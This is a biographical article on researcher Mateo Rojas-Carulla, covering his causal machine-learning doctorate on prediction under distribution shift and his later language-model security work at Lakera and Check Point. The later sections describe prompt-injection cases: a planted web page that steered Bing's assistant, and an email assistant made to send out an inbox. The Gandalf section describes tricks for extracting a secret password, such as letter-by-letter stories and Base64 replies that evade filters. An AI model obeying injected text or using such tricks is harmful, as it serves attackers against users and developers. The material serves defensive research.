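# Mateo Rojas-Carulla: from causal machine learning to co-founding Lakera

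## His career in outline and the two problems he worked on

Mateo Rojas-Carulla is a machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Lakera, a Zurich company that makes software to protect AI systems from malicious text. His academic work dealt with prediction under changing conditions, where a model learns from one set of data and must then make predictions on data that looks different. At Lakera he turned to the security of large language models, which learn from text and can follow written instructions to produce text or code.

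He finished university around 2012 and, after a short time in banking and a job at a start-up, did a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He submitted his thesis in September 2018. He also did research at Facebook and worked as a software engineer at Google. According to Check Point, the cybersecurity company that later bought Lakera, he founded it with David Haber and Matthias Kraft in 2021. His usual title there was chief scientist, although a photo caption in Goldman (2024), *Lakera snags $20 million*, gives it as CPO, normally short for chief product officer. Atomico (2025), a venture capital firm that had invested in Lakera, announced the sale to Check Point on 16 September 2025. Rojas-Carulla is now Check Point's Head of Research for AI Agent Security. Salivio (2026) quoted him under that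 title in *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* in January 2026, and The Org's *Mateo Rojas*, an undated profile in an online staff directory, lists the same post.

### From finance to machine learning

Rojas-Carulla trained in applied mathematics and computer science, partly in the French education system. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Learning Transferable Representations* (2018), he thanked one teacher for grounding him in mathematics at high school and another for her support during "prépa", the demanding preparatory classes that French students take before the entrance examinations for engineering schools. He holds an engineering degree from one of those schools, École des Ponts ParisTech, and a Master's in Advanced Study in Mathematics from Cambridge. The Org gives no dates for either degree.

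Rojas-Carulla did not set out to work in AI. He told the podcaster Joe Colantonio, in TestGuild's *AI and the New Era of Cybersecurity Threats with Mateo Rojas-Carulla* (December 2024), that he had studied to become a quant, an analyst who builds the mathematical models behind financial trading. He joined a bank and decided "after a very short time" that the work was not for him. He did not name the bank, but The Org lists a post as a quant at Credit Suisse.

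Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had its first big successes just as he was leaving university, and these drew him away from finance. He singled out AlexNet, a network that in 2012 beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising what was in photographs from a large test collection called ImageNet. Watching this while in finance, he concluded that machine learning was "the thing you want to be doing right now".

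Rojas-Carulla joined a start-up that was building language models. It was probably Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, since *Lakera*, Welcome to the Jungle's recruitment profile of the firm, lists him as a former machine learning engineer there. Many phrases sound alike, so speech-recognition software uses a language model to estimate which words are likely to follow one another and choose between the phrases. He remembered a lot of manual work, and jobs that would now take a week took two months. He also thought those early models were more like today's than people tend to assume. He told TestGuild that the architectures, scale and available computing power were different, but that the systems worked alike in many ways.

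Rojas-Carulla had played the board game Go since high school and was certain that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that went on to defeat one of the world's best players in 2016, stood no chance. He said in the interview that six to eight years earlier, around the time of his doctorate, he would have expected much of the excitement about AI to fade.

### Distribution shift

The models he studied for the doctorate learn from examples that come with the right answer attached, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or an email with the label "spam". Write x for the input, y for the answer, and h for the rule that leads from one to the other. Training searches among the rules open to the model for the one that makes the average error

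(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible over n examples, where ℓ measures how far each prediction falls from the right answer. The sum contains the training examples and nothing else. Any clue that lowers it will do, even one that has little to do with the answer.

The thesis gives the example of a set of training photographs in which most of the dogs are resting in their beds. A model that relies on blankets and cushions to identify dogs will score well on these photographs, and on test photographs from the same collection. But it may fail badly on a photograph of a dog playing outside, where there is no blanket, even though nothing about dogs has changed.

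This problem is called distribution shift. The data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it was trained on. Rojas-Carulla thought this was everywhere in practice. A spam filter is trained on the attacks that reached one group of users and then has to protect people who receive different ones. A music service has data on its existing listeners' habits, but a new subscriber's taste may be unlike any of theirs. A language program may be trained on Wikipedia, which isn't written the way most people write.

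Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help much. After training on a million more photographs of dogs in bed, the model would depend on blankets as much as before. Researchers can use statistical theory to work out how many examples a model needs before its error on new cases settles close to its training error, but the guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution.

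No method can work under every possible shift in the data. Rojas-Carulla illustrated this with an extreme case in which two datasets contain the same inputs but opposite labels, so that everything marked "yes" in one is marked "no" in the other. Each dataset may be easy to learn separately, but a model trained on both does little better than guessing. Anyone who wants a model to carry over to new data therefore has to assume that something stays the same, and it is difficult to identify what that is.

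### Causes, effects and the causal graph

Rojas-Carulla looked for that something in the study of cause and effect. In *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems profile from his fourth year as a doctoral student, he summed up his main interest as how causality "can provide a language for distribution shift".

Most prediction relies only on correlation. If two quantities rise and fall together, a model can use one to predict the other without explaining why they are linked. In his thesis, Rojas-Carulla uses a well-known example from a 2012 article by Franz Messerli, who found that countries where people eat more chocolate also have more Nobel prize winners. In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had set out three possible explanations for such a link: the first quantity causes the second, the second causes the first, or a third causes both. Rojas-Carulla noted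 that correlations can arise in other ways too, but in this case he favoured a common cause, perhaps national wealth, which pays for both chocolate and good schools. If he was right, giving people free chocolate would not increase a country's number of Nobel prize winners.

A causal graph is a drawing of such a claim. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first directly influences the second. In the chocolate example, arrows run from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but not between chocolate and prizes. The arrows show what would happen if somebody stepped in and changed a variable, which correlation cannot show.

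Causal relationships have a direction. Age affects height, for example, but height does not affect age. Moving a child ten years forward in time, if it were possible, would make her taller, but stretching her would not make her older. The thesis expresses this asymmetry with the equation Y = X + N, where X is the cause, Y the effect and N random noise with mean μ. Fixing X at 5 makes Y vary around 5 + μ, but fixing Y at 5 does not affect X. The equals sign therefore works in only one direction, like an instruction to compute Y from X.

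Causal direction matters for prediction when the population changes. Age and height together can be described as the spread of ages plus the heights typical of each age, or as the spread of heights plus the ages typical of each height. Both descriptions are correct, and neither has an advantage on a single set of data. But a typical fourteen-year-old is about as tall in a secondary school as in the town around it, while someone 1.65 metres tall is probably a teenager in the school and an adult in the town. Only the relation from cause to effect stays the same across the two populations. The blanket in the dog photographs is a weak clue for a similar reason. It appears with the dog because owners photograph their pets at home, so the link would disappear if they stopped doing that.

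All this depends on having the right arrows, which are often hard to establish. The standard method is a randomised experiment, like a drug trial in which chance decides who gets the medicine. Without randomisation, a doctor might give the drug mainly to rich patients, who recover more often anyway. But many such experiments are unethical or impossible, so in much practical work the graph is partly an assumption. Rojas-Carulla remarked, for example, that no group of countries will let researchers tamper with its interest rates.

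### Prompt injection

The problem he took up at Lakera comes from the way large language models take in text. A developer who builds an application on such a model writes instructions for it. The user adds a question, and the application may add a document needed for the answer. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them more weight, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. The model can then treat a sentence in the document as a command, even though the developer meant it as material to read.

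In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by giving a model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can enter the text directly or put it in a document the model reads. Rojas-Carulla compared it to "an arbitrary executable hiding in a document", meaning a program written in ordinary language that runs when the model reads the document.

He thought this was new to computer security, and compared a language model with an automated trading system to explain why. The trading system may be extremely complex, but its builders know that it takes in market data and produces orders to buy or sell, and they can set limits on both. A language model accepts almost any text, and often images and sound, and can respond with essays, translations or working code. He called these properties "universal interfaces" and "universal capabilities". Because of them, developers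 can no longer list in advance what their software will receive or what it might do.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the model may later read it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, web pages, support tickets and the results that other software tools return as possible hiding places.

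Rojas-Carulla illustrated the indirect kind with an experiment in which researchers put up a web page about a camera that did not exist and added instructions for any language model that read it. When someone asked the AI search assistant in Microsoft's Bing for the best camera, the model read this page along with genuine ones, left competing products out of its answer and recommended the invented camera. The user had done nothing wrong, and the researchers had not touched Bing's own systems. He expected website owners to adopt the trick as a successor to search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a page to the top of search results. Nearly two years later, Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) treated hidden instructions as a risk to businesses and their sensitive data.

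The camera example also helps distinguish prompt injection from a jailbreak, which is a user's direct attempt to make a model break the rules it was trained to follow, such as a rule against giving dangerous advice. Recommending a camera breaks no such rule, so a model that refuses every harmful request could still be tricked by the page. Direct injection is harder to tell apart from a jailbreak because the user types both. A jailbreak gets around limits that the model's maker set in training, while a direct injection overrides the instructions given by the developer of a particular application. A single message can do both, and people often use the terms loosely.

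In Rojas-Carulla's experience, companies worried too much about direct attacks and too little about indirect ones. They assumed a chatbot for customers was risky and one for staff was safe, since employees have little reason to attack their own employer. But an internal chatbot usually answers by searching the company's files, and some of those files come from outside the company, for instance as email attachments. An attacker who gets one document into the collection can mislead an employee who trusts the chatbot's answers, perhaps with false information or a link to a fraudulent site.

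The damage from an injection depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a browser, so that it can act. A successful injection lets the attacker use those tools. If the agent can send and delete messages, whoever wrote the hidden text can, in effect, do the same. The risk was becoming more pressing by the time Salivio quoted him. He said that agents that fetch documents and carry out automated tasks had begun to appear at scale in working systems only in the last quarter of 2025.

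One defence is a guardrail, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. Lakera sells one, which Rojas-Carulla has called an "AI firewall". A guardrail has to recognise attacks in any language or format the model can process, which in his view requires AI. But if the guardrail is just another language model, the same attack may work on both. He also recommended older precautions, above all strict control over which data each user and model can reach, which prevents a model from leaking files it has no permission to open.

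These measures reduce the danger but do not remove its source, because the model still reads instructions and data as the same kind of text. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

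## Doctoral research on prediction when data change, to 2019

Richard Turner and Bernhard Schölkopf supervised Rojas-Carulla's doctorate in a joint Cambridge–Tübingen programme, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jonas Peters, who later moved from Tübingen to the University of Copenhagen, co-authored Rojas-Carulla's main paper. In his thesis, Rojas-Carulla credited Peters with shaping his critical thinking and also thanked Niklas Pfister, who later became a scientist at Lakera.

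The longest part of the thesis deals with domain generalisation, a hard form of distribution shift in which a model learns from several sources of data and must then predict on a new source without having seen any examples from it. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2018), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed using only inputs whose relation to the target stays the same across sources.

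### The invariant set

The standard approach to several sources is pooling, which means merging all the data and fitting one model that uses every input. This makes sense if the inputs as a whole relate to the target in the same way in every source, an assumption that statisticians call covariate shift. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues made the weaker assumption that some group of inputs, which they called an invariant set, keeps the same relation to the target in every source. The values of those inputs may still vary widely between sources, and so may the way the remaining inputs relate to the target.

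Rojas-Carulla and his co-authors called this a strong assumption because researchers can check it on the sources they already have but not on the new one.

A causal graph can help find an invariant set. If all the sources share one graph and differ only because some variables have been interfered with, the direct causes of the target form an invariant set, provided that the target itself has not been interfered with. Each variable has its own equation, and interfering with a variable replaces only that variable's equation. If the target's equation is unchanged, the same causes still produce the same range of outcomes.

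In the thesis, Rojas-Carulla gives the example of performance at work, which might depend on years of good education in the same way in every country. The assumption would fail if employers in one country started to judge performance differently, because that would change the equation that determines the target, performance.

### A worked example

Take a target Y with one cause, X, and one effect, Z:

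Y = X + e

Z = gY + n

Here X and the noise terms e and n are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number g sets how strongly Z responds to Y, and only g differs between sources.

If all the training data come from a source where g = 1, Z is a noisy copy of Y, and the best predictor is (X + Z)/2. It misses Y by (e − n)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5. A predictor that uses X alone misses by e, so its mean squared error is 1, twice as large.

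In a new source with g = −1, the first predictor is off by X + 1.5e − 0.5n, so its error rises to 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, seven times its training error. The predictor that uses only X still has an error of 1, because g does not appear in the equation for Y.

Keeping Z is sometimes better, though. The predictor (X + Z)/2 beats X alone when g is between about 0.4 and 2.6. Outside that range it does worse, and its error grows without limit as g moves further away, so the choice depends on how much g is likely to change.

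Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a more general version of this model, in which each source draws its own g at random. They proved that if g varies around zero, predicting from the causes alone does, on average, at least as well as pooling. If g varies around another value, the guarantee holds only if the variation is large enough.

### The worst-case guarantee

The paper's main theorem imagines an adversary who chooses the new source. The adversary may pick any distribution that preserves the relation between the invariant set S and the target. For a predictor f, the worst-case error is then the largest value of

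E[(Y − f(X))²]

that the adversary can bring about. According to the theorem, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S],

the average value of Y given the inputs in S. The authors proved this for linear predictors and then extended it to all continuous functions.

The proof compares f_S with a rival predictor that may use every input. The adversary can turn any allowed source into a second allowed source by making the inputs outside S independent of everything else, while leaving S and the target Y unchanged. Those inputs then contain no information about Y, so the rival cannot beat f_S on the second source. The error of f_S is the same on both sources, since f_S does not use those inputs. So whatever error f_S makes on the first source, the rival's error is at least as large on the second.

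In the worked example, the adversary could start from the source with g = 1 and shuffle the values of Z among the examples. This would raise the error of (X + Z)/2 from 0.5 to 2, while the error of predicting from X alone would stay at 1.

This cautious standard doesn't depend on how likely such a source is, and someone who expects only mild changes may reasonably prefer to keep Z.

### Finding the set from data

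Researchers rarely know the causal graph, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for an invariant set in the training data. For every subset of the inputs, it fits a linear regression to the merged data and computes the residuals, the gaps between the actual and predicted values, on examples kept aside for validation. It then runs a statistical test of whether the residuals have the same distribution in every source, and accepts the subset if the test finds no significant difference. Finally, it picks the accepted subset with the lowest validation error.

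The worked example shows how this plays out. Suppose there are two training sources of equal size, one with g = 1 and the other with g = 0. With plenty of data, the four possible subsets give these mean squared errors:

| Inputs used | Error at g = 1 | Error at g = 0 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepted and chosen |
| Z | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | Rejected |
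| X and Z | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.86 | Rejected |

Pooling uses both inputs because together they give the lowest average error. The algorithm rejects that pair because the residuals are more spread out in one source than in the other, and it selects X instead.

But if g were 1 in both sources, the residuals would match for all four subsets. The algorithm would accept them all and choose X and Z together, the same predictor that fails at g = −1. The authors acknowledge that the search can exclude only variables whose distribution shifts between the training sources. They confirmed this in a simulation with six inputs, where the algorithm usually dropped the non-causes they had altered between sources and usually kept the others.

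They accepted this because they wanted good predictions more than a correct list of causes. In 2016, Peters and two other researchers had published a method that looks for the causes by keeping only the inputs that appear in every invariant set. If all the sources are identical, that method selects no inputs and can only predict the average, whereas the algorithm of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues selects every input.

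The search also quickly becomes slow, because each extra input doubles the number of subsets. Checking the 64 subsets of six inputs took 0.067 seconds, and checking the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs took 1.57 seconds. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets. For such cases, the authors proposed a greedy search, which adds or removes one input at a time and has no theoretical guarantee. They also suggested first reducing the number of inputs with the Lasso, a form of regression that gives most inputs a weight of zero.

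When a few labelled examples from the new source are available, the inputs outside the invariant set, Z, can also help with prediction. To use them, the authors treated Z as if it were missing from the old sources. Their method estimates the missing values, uses the completed data to update its estimate of how all the variables vary together, and repeats. In simulations it usually beat a model trained on the new source alone, but its errors did not differ significantly from those of the best existing method.

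### Experiments on simulated data, yeast and schools

In the main simulation, three of the six inputs were causes of the target and three were not. Each training source had 4,000 examples, and the experiment was repeated 100 times with the number of sources varying from two to six. The algorithm beat pooling throughout. With more than four sources it recovered an invariant set, and with more than five it predicted as well as a model given the true causes. Pooling also improved with more sources. Rojas-Carulla suggested that pooling gives less weight to an input whose relation to the target varies visibly across the training data.

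The yeast experiment was a harder test than the simulations, because simulated data follow the assumptions by design. The data recorded the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples from unaltered yeast and 1,479 samples from yeast with one known gene deleted. The authors treated these two groups as two sources. For each target gene, they used the Lasso to choose the ten most useful other genes as inputs. They then set aside an experiment in which one of those ten had been deleted, trained on everything else, and predicted the target's activity in the missing experiment.

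In 39 of these problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target, so it still helped predict the target after the deletion, and pooling did well. In another 269, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it. Pooling did worse in this second group because it still used a correlation that the deletion had broken. Predicting the target's average activity worked comparatively well in the second group but not in the first. The invariant method gave reasonable predictions in both groups and made fewer severe errors than pooling in the second. It also performed about as well as a model built with prior knowledge of whether to ignore the deleted gene.

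This is good evidence for the method, but the conditions were favourable. Deleting a gene is almost exactly the kind of interference that the theory describes, and the authors had picked the 269 problems for their strong, misleading correlations. They also tried the School dataset, which contains pupils' exam results from many schools, and the method performed only as well as pooling. They thought the schools might not differ enough for the method to help. Its practical value therefore depends on large differences between sources, and on enough of those differences appearing in the training data.

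A suitable set of inputs may also not exist. Rojas-Carulla pointed out in the thesis that most classification problems involve predicting a cause from its effects. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the writer's intention produces the image, so the label comes before the inputs. Individual pixels are not useful causes either, since the same pixel can show something different in every picture. He hoped that a model could instead learn higher-level features with a stable relation to the label, but his theorem and algorithm do not include a method for finding them.

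### Competing experts

Another project in the thesis used neural networks instead of linear models. Giambattista Parascandolo, Niki Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf wanted a program to work out how a set of images had been altered and undo the changes, without labels or matching pairs of images. Rojas-Carulla contributed ideas and some of the writing but did not work on the implementation.

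The team altered handwritten digits in ten ways, by shifting them in one of eight directions, inverting the contrast or adding noise. Ten small networks, called "experts", each tried to restore every altered digit, and another network scored how much the results looked like ordinary digits. The team trained only the highest-scoring expert further on that digit, so each expert tended to specialise. In seven of ten runs, every expert learned to undo exactly one change. An existing digit classifier was about 40% accurate on the altered images and close to 99% accurate on the restored ones. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, which they had not been trained on. However, the team had chosen changes that this type of network can reverse fairly easily, and left out rotations because the networks cannot reverse them.

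### Few-shot learning

With Matthias Bauer and others, he studied few-shot learning, in which a model must recognise new classes of object from a few labelled pictures. They trained an ordinary deep network on a large set of familiar classes and reused the features it had learned, whereas many researchers were training models on long series of small practice tasks. They also used the network's final weights for the familiar classes to estimate sensible weights for a new class.

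On miniImageNet, a standard test, the model had to choose among five new classes. It was 56.3% accurate after one example of each and 73.9% after five. Prototypical Networks had the best published results in Rojas-Carulla's comparison, at 49.4% and 68.2%. Much of the model's lead came from using a deeper network, since a shallower one reached only about 65% with five examples. This supports the thesis's advice that practitioners put most of their effort into learning good features. It also makes the comparison weaker evidence for the new statistical method itself.

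### Cause and effect between words and images

People know that a virus can cause death, but a computer can't easily tell from the two words alone which causes the other. Algorithms that infer causal direction need many paired measurements, such as the altitude and temperature of many towns, and a pair of words supplies only one. Rojas-Carulla, Marco Baroni and David Lopez-Paz therefore used what they called a proxy variable. They took 10,000 common words and measured how closely each was related to "virus" and to "death" in Wikipedia. This gave them 10,000 pairs of numbers, enough for an algorithm to look for signs of a causal direction.

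To test the idea, they paid online workers to think of 10,000 word pairs and asked 20 other workers to vote on the causal direction of each. They kept the 1,970 pairs on which at least 18 voters agreed. Their method got up to 75% of these right, compared with 59% for the simple rule that the cause comes first in a sentence. An ordinary classifier given the words' numerical representations reached 85%, but Rojas-Carulla noted that nobody could tell whether it had detected a causal signal or something else.

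The team compared the brightness of random patches to tell an original photograph from a version redrawn in an artistic style, and was right 72% of the time. They also put eight shuffled frames back in the right order, but only for one video, of ink spreading in water. The word pairs are in Facebook Research's public code repository, so this was probably the research he did at Facebook.

Rojas-Carulla also worked on topics he left out of the thesis. He co-wrote *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, a 2017 paper on fairness in automated decisions. According to his Max Planck Institute profile, he had moved on to deep learning methods for biological data by his fourth year.

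## From Google to Lakera, 2019 to 2024

Rojas-Carulla worked at Google as a software engineer, but little about his time there is public. His biography on Lakera's website gives no dates, team or projects. He probably took the job after his doctorate. According to his guest biography for ZenML's podcast, he was amazed by the careful processes that keep ordinary software safe and reliable at Google and Facebook. Lakera began as an attempt to bring similar discipline to machine learning.

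### The founders and their first aim

Before founding Lakera with Rojas-Carulla in 2021, Haber and Kraft worked together at Daedalean, which develops autonomous flight systems. Haber became head of AI there in under a year and Kraft was head of visual positioning, according to Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*, an announcement by the investor Citi Ventures. Haber had also built AI systems for healthcare and finance. Kraft, a physicist by training, had built a camera-based substitute for GPS, according to ZenML's *Matthias Kraft*. Rojas-Carulla brought his research on distribution shift and his experience at Google and Facebook.

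In a 2023 Snyk interview, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, Haber described the problem they wanted to solve. A neural network that is right 97% of the time may be a good one, but aviation can demand a failure rate of one in a billion. His answer was to state exactly where a system should work, test it there and make sure nobody runs it anywhere else.

By August 2022, when Rojas-Carulla and Kraft were guests on ZenML's *Safe and Testable Computer Vision with Lakera*, Lakera was building tools to test computer vision, software that interprets images. Developers used its product MLTest to look for weaknesses in a model before release. Lakera argued that developers too often discovered such weaknesses only after release, for instance when a system failed to detect pedestrians at night. In November 2022 Lakera released a set of tests for digital pathology, in which software analyses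 images of tissue samples.

### Faults in training data

Rojas-Carulla wrote several articles about this work for Lakera's website. In *Test machine learning the right way*, he advised developers to ask whether they had the wrong data and whether they had the right data. Wrong data contains errors, such as missing values, incorrect labels or corrupted files. Duplicates also count as wrong data, because the same image can end up in both the training and validation sets, so developers test the model on something it has already seen. Data without errors may still lack something the system needs. For example, a self-driving car trained on roads without roundabouts will probably handle them badly.

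He recommended writing automatic tests for both problems. One test might catch images of the wrong shape. Another might use metadata to check that a medical dataset has enough scans from patients of each gender, or that a driving dataset has enough night images. He wrote that many teams put this off until they had a prototype, then lost time to unnoticed faults. Such tests can only find gaps that someone has thought to look for.

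*Why we need better data management for mission-critical AI* addressed regulators as well as engineers. Rojas-Carulla began with Public Health England, which lost COVID-19 test results by mishandling an Excel file. About 16,000 cases went unreported for days, and nobody told those people's contacts to isolate. He thought machine learning made such mistakes more dangerous, because the data also determines how the program behaves. He cited an investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The software was right 61% of the time, but Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk and then not reoffend.

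The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 required training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. Rojas-Carulla called this a good start but wanted more precise definitions. He suggested starting with a data safety working group's published list of data properties and adapting it to each application.

The dates on Lakera's website don't reliably show when he wrote these articles. His author page dates three of his early articles 13 November 2024, although one of them had appeared elsewhere on 17 May 2023. The site has clearly re-dated old posts, since Lakera's *The computer vision bias trilogy* (2022) shows both its original date in April 2022 and a later date of 1 December 2023. The data-management article is dated 4 December 2023, but its newest references are from 2021, so he probably wrote it in 2021 or soon after. The original date of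 the article on data faults is uncertain.

### Stress-testing an image model

In *Stress-test your models to avoid bad surprises*, another article without a reliable date, Rojas-Carulla explained how to find the point at which a vision model breaks. The method depends on metamorphic relations, which are changes to an image that have a known effect on the right answer. A rotated dog is still a dog, for example, and a mirrored picture of a gauge should give a mirrored reading. Testers can therefore make as many new test images as they like without labelling them by hand. The test works like this:

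1. Choose a change that the system is likely to meet in use, such as pixels lost in transmission.
2. Apply a mild version of it to the test images and work out the new right answers.
3. Run the model on the altered images and count how many of its predictions break.
4. Make the change stronger and repeat.

In his example, the model entered a higher-risk zone once more than 20% of its predictions had become unstable. Developers can then collect more images of the kind that caused the trouble or tell users about the limit.

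In *Not All mAPs are Equal* (2023), a guest post for the computer-vision company Roboflow, Rojas-Carulla applied the method to photographs of construction sites. He compared three models that detect objects such as people and safety vests. Model A was trained on the original photographs, and model B on both the originals and altered versions, including blurred and noisy ones. Model C was model A with further training on flipped images. All three scored about 0.5 on mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how well a model finds and labels objects.

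In the stress test, Model B did better than Model A on blurred and geometrically altered images but much worse on noisy ones, even though its training had included noisy images. These differences cancelled out, and both models received an overall risk score of 44, where higher is worse. Model C scored 49 and did worse than B even on flipped images, the only thing its extra training was for. Lakera reported that other leading object detectors could also fail on the kinds of altered images they had trained on.

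So two models with the same average score can have different weaknesses, and a developer who expects blurry pictures should choose B over A. But Rojas-Carulla used only one dataset and altered the photographs artificially. He did not check whether the risk score predicts failures on a real construction site. The post also advertised MLTest.

### Gandalf

Lakera's move to language models began with a one-day internal hackathon. A blue team gave ChatGPT a password and built defences to keep it secret, while a red team tried to get ChatGPT to reveal it. Lakera then turned the contest into Gandalf, a public game in which anyone could join the red team. *YOU TOO SHALL PASS*, an article about Gandalf by the GitHub user rachlllg, dates the hackathon to April 2023.

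Snyk introduced Haber as Gandalf's creator, but in the same interview he said "we built" it. Lakera names the software engineer Max Mathys as one of the original developers. Mathys also presented the game in Lakera's *Gandalf Livestream* (2023) with his colleagues Natalie Wu and Václav Volhejn. The credit therefore belongs to a team at Lakera, and it is unclear what Rojas-Carulla contributed.

In Gandalf, the player has to get a language model to reveal a password. The basic defence is an instruction in plain English to keep the password secret. Asking "What's the password?" is enough at the start, but each new level has stronger defences.

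Players found many ways around them. Rojas-Carulla told TestGuild that emojis and distraction worked very well. A player might ask for a story about the history of the internet for each letter of the password, and the model would give the letters away while carrying out the task. Others wrote in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. The model can read Base64 and reply in it, so a filter that searches the reply for the password will not find it.

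He said that children of 10 or 11 had beaten every level. He considered this one of the biggest changes in computer security, because an attacker no longer needed to be a programmer and could succeed with just creativity and a command of English.

About 20 days after the game's release, Lakera had counted more than 200,000 players and nearly nine million interactions, with over 50 prompts a second at peak. Later in 2023, Haber told Snyk that the game had drawn more than half a million players. In December 2024, Rojas-Carulla put the total at over a million players and 40 million prompts. Goldman had reported "millions of users" that July, but Rojas-Carulla's lower figure is probably safer.

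### Lakera Guard

Companies that saw the game began asking Lakera for the defences behind it. Rojas-Carulla recalled that the founders told them this was a bad idea, because Gandalf was a game. But the founders learned from the requests what companies needed. Executives at large firms were telling their staff to build products with language models as fast as they could, and security was the main obstacle. Rojas-Carulla thought AI needed protection at every stage from development onwards, but that it was most urgent to check data as it entered and left a working model. Lakera built Guard to do this and released a test version in August 2023, according to Startupticker.ch.

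Guard has a single API endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for its customers. When someone types a question, the bank's software sends the text to Guard before passing it to the language model. Guard checks the text against the bank's policy, and the bank can block any text that violates it. The chatbot's answer can go through a similar check before it reaches the customer. Goldman said a policy might forbid, for example, talking about competitors or revealing financial data.

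The customer's security team sets the policy. Rojas-Carulla considered this important because one team may have to protect hundreds of products, each built by different people. Some may run on ChatGPT and others on a small Llama model with quite different weaknesses. With Guard, the team can apply the same rules to all of them without studying each model.

Lakera trained Guard on attacks from its own researchers, public information about attacks and what people typed into Gandalf. The company told Goldman that the game was producing tens of thousands of new attacks every day. Haber stressed that Guard ran on Lakera's own models rather than an off-the-shelf one such as ChatGPT.

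According to Carbonara and colleagues, user tests showed that Guard caught over 97.6% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 0.16% of harmless ones. At those rates, most of Guard's alarms would be false if attacks were rare enough. If 1,000 of a million prompts were malicious, for example, Guard would catch about 976 of them and miss 24, but it would also flag about 1,600 harmless prompts. The figures come from an investor, and Carbonara and colleagues did not describe the prompts used in the tests.

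### Funding

Lakera launched publicly on 12 October 2023 and announced $10 million in funding the same day. The Swiss firm Redalpine led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023). Fly Ventures, Inovia Capital and individual investors including the co-founders of Snyk also took part, according to Silicon Canals' *Swiss-based Lakera AI launches to secure generative AI applications in the enterprise*. Startupticker.ch reported that the round closed in early 2023, so the investors may have committed their money before Gandalf existed.

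On 24 July 2024 the company announced another $20 million, which brought its total funding to $30 million. Atomico led the round, with Citi Ventures, Dropbox Ventures and Redalpine participating, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera AI raises $20M to ward off malicious prompts on generative AI* (2024). Lakera did not disclose its valuation. Goldman reported that Citi and Dropbox were also using Lakera's software.

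### His job titles

Rojas-Carulla held at least three titles at Lakera before the sale. In August 2022 he was chief technology officer and Kraft was chief product officer, according to ZenML. Roboflow still introduced him as chief technology officer in May 2023. The two men apparently swapped jobs in the following year. A copy of Lakera's careers page from May 2024 lists "Mateo" as chief product officer, which matches the caption in Goldman's article that July.

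When Citi Ventures announced its investment in Lakera in August 2024, Carbonara and colleagues called him CSO. CSO can also stand for chief security officer, but his title appears in full as chief scientist on a later version of the careers page. He probably took that post in the summer of 2024. It may have been slightly earlier, because Lakera supplied the photograph for Goldman's article and the caption could have been out of date.

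## Research on language-model security at Lakera and Check Point, 2025 and 2026

Rojas-Carulla thought defending language models was primarily an AI problem because their inputs and outputs are open-ended. In his December 2024 interview with TestGuild, he compared the task to building a self-driving car for roads that an adversary keeps making harder, with pedestrians "appearing out of nowhere".

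He warned that a language model used naively as a guard creates "a single point of failure", and he also wanted ordinary access controls. Lakera had built a small assistant to summarise incoming email, and a single hostile message could make it send the whole inbox to an attacker. Restricting which data and functions an assistant can reach limits what such a message can do. He returned to access controls in the Tessl podcast episode *Navigating AI Security with Gandalf's Creator* (2025), which discussed "over-permission", or giving a system more access than it needs.

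He was "not particularly concerned" about AI becoming conscious, although he thought it important that some people study the question. He worried much more about over-reliance. He expected agents to become so productive that people would slowly stop reviewing the agents' work, even as critical infrastructure came to depend on it.

### Niklas Pfister and D-SEC

Niklas Pfister, whom Rojas-Carulla had thanked in his thesis, became a central figure in Lakera's research. Pfister is a statistician who did his doctorate at ETH Zurich under Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters, who co-wrote Rojas-Carulla's main doctoral paper. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Niklas Andreas Pfister, Associate Professor*, he joined its mathematics department in January 2020, worked in the Copenhagen Causality Lab and became an associate professor in August 2023. By January 2025 he was at Lakera and was the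 first of 26 authors on its largest study, with Rojas-Carulla listed last.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual ways of testing a defence. Many testers use a fixed collection of published attacks, which model makers may already have learned to block, whereas real attackers adapt after each refusal. Testers also tend to overlook how a defence affects ordinary users. For example, blocking every message would stop all attacks but make the product unusable.

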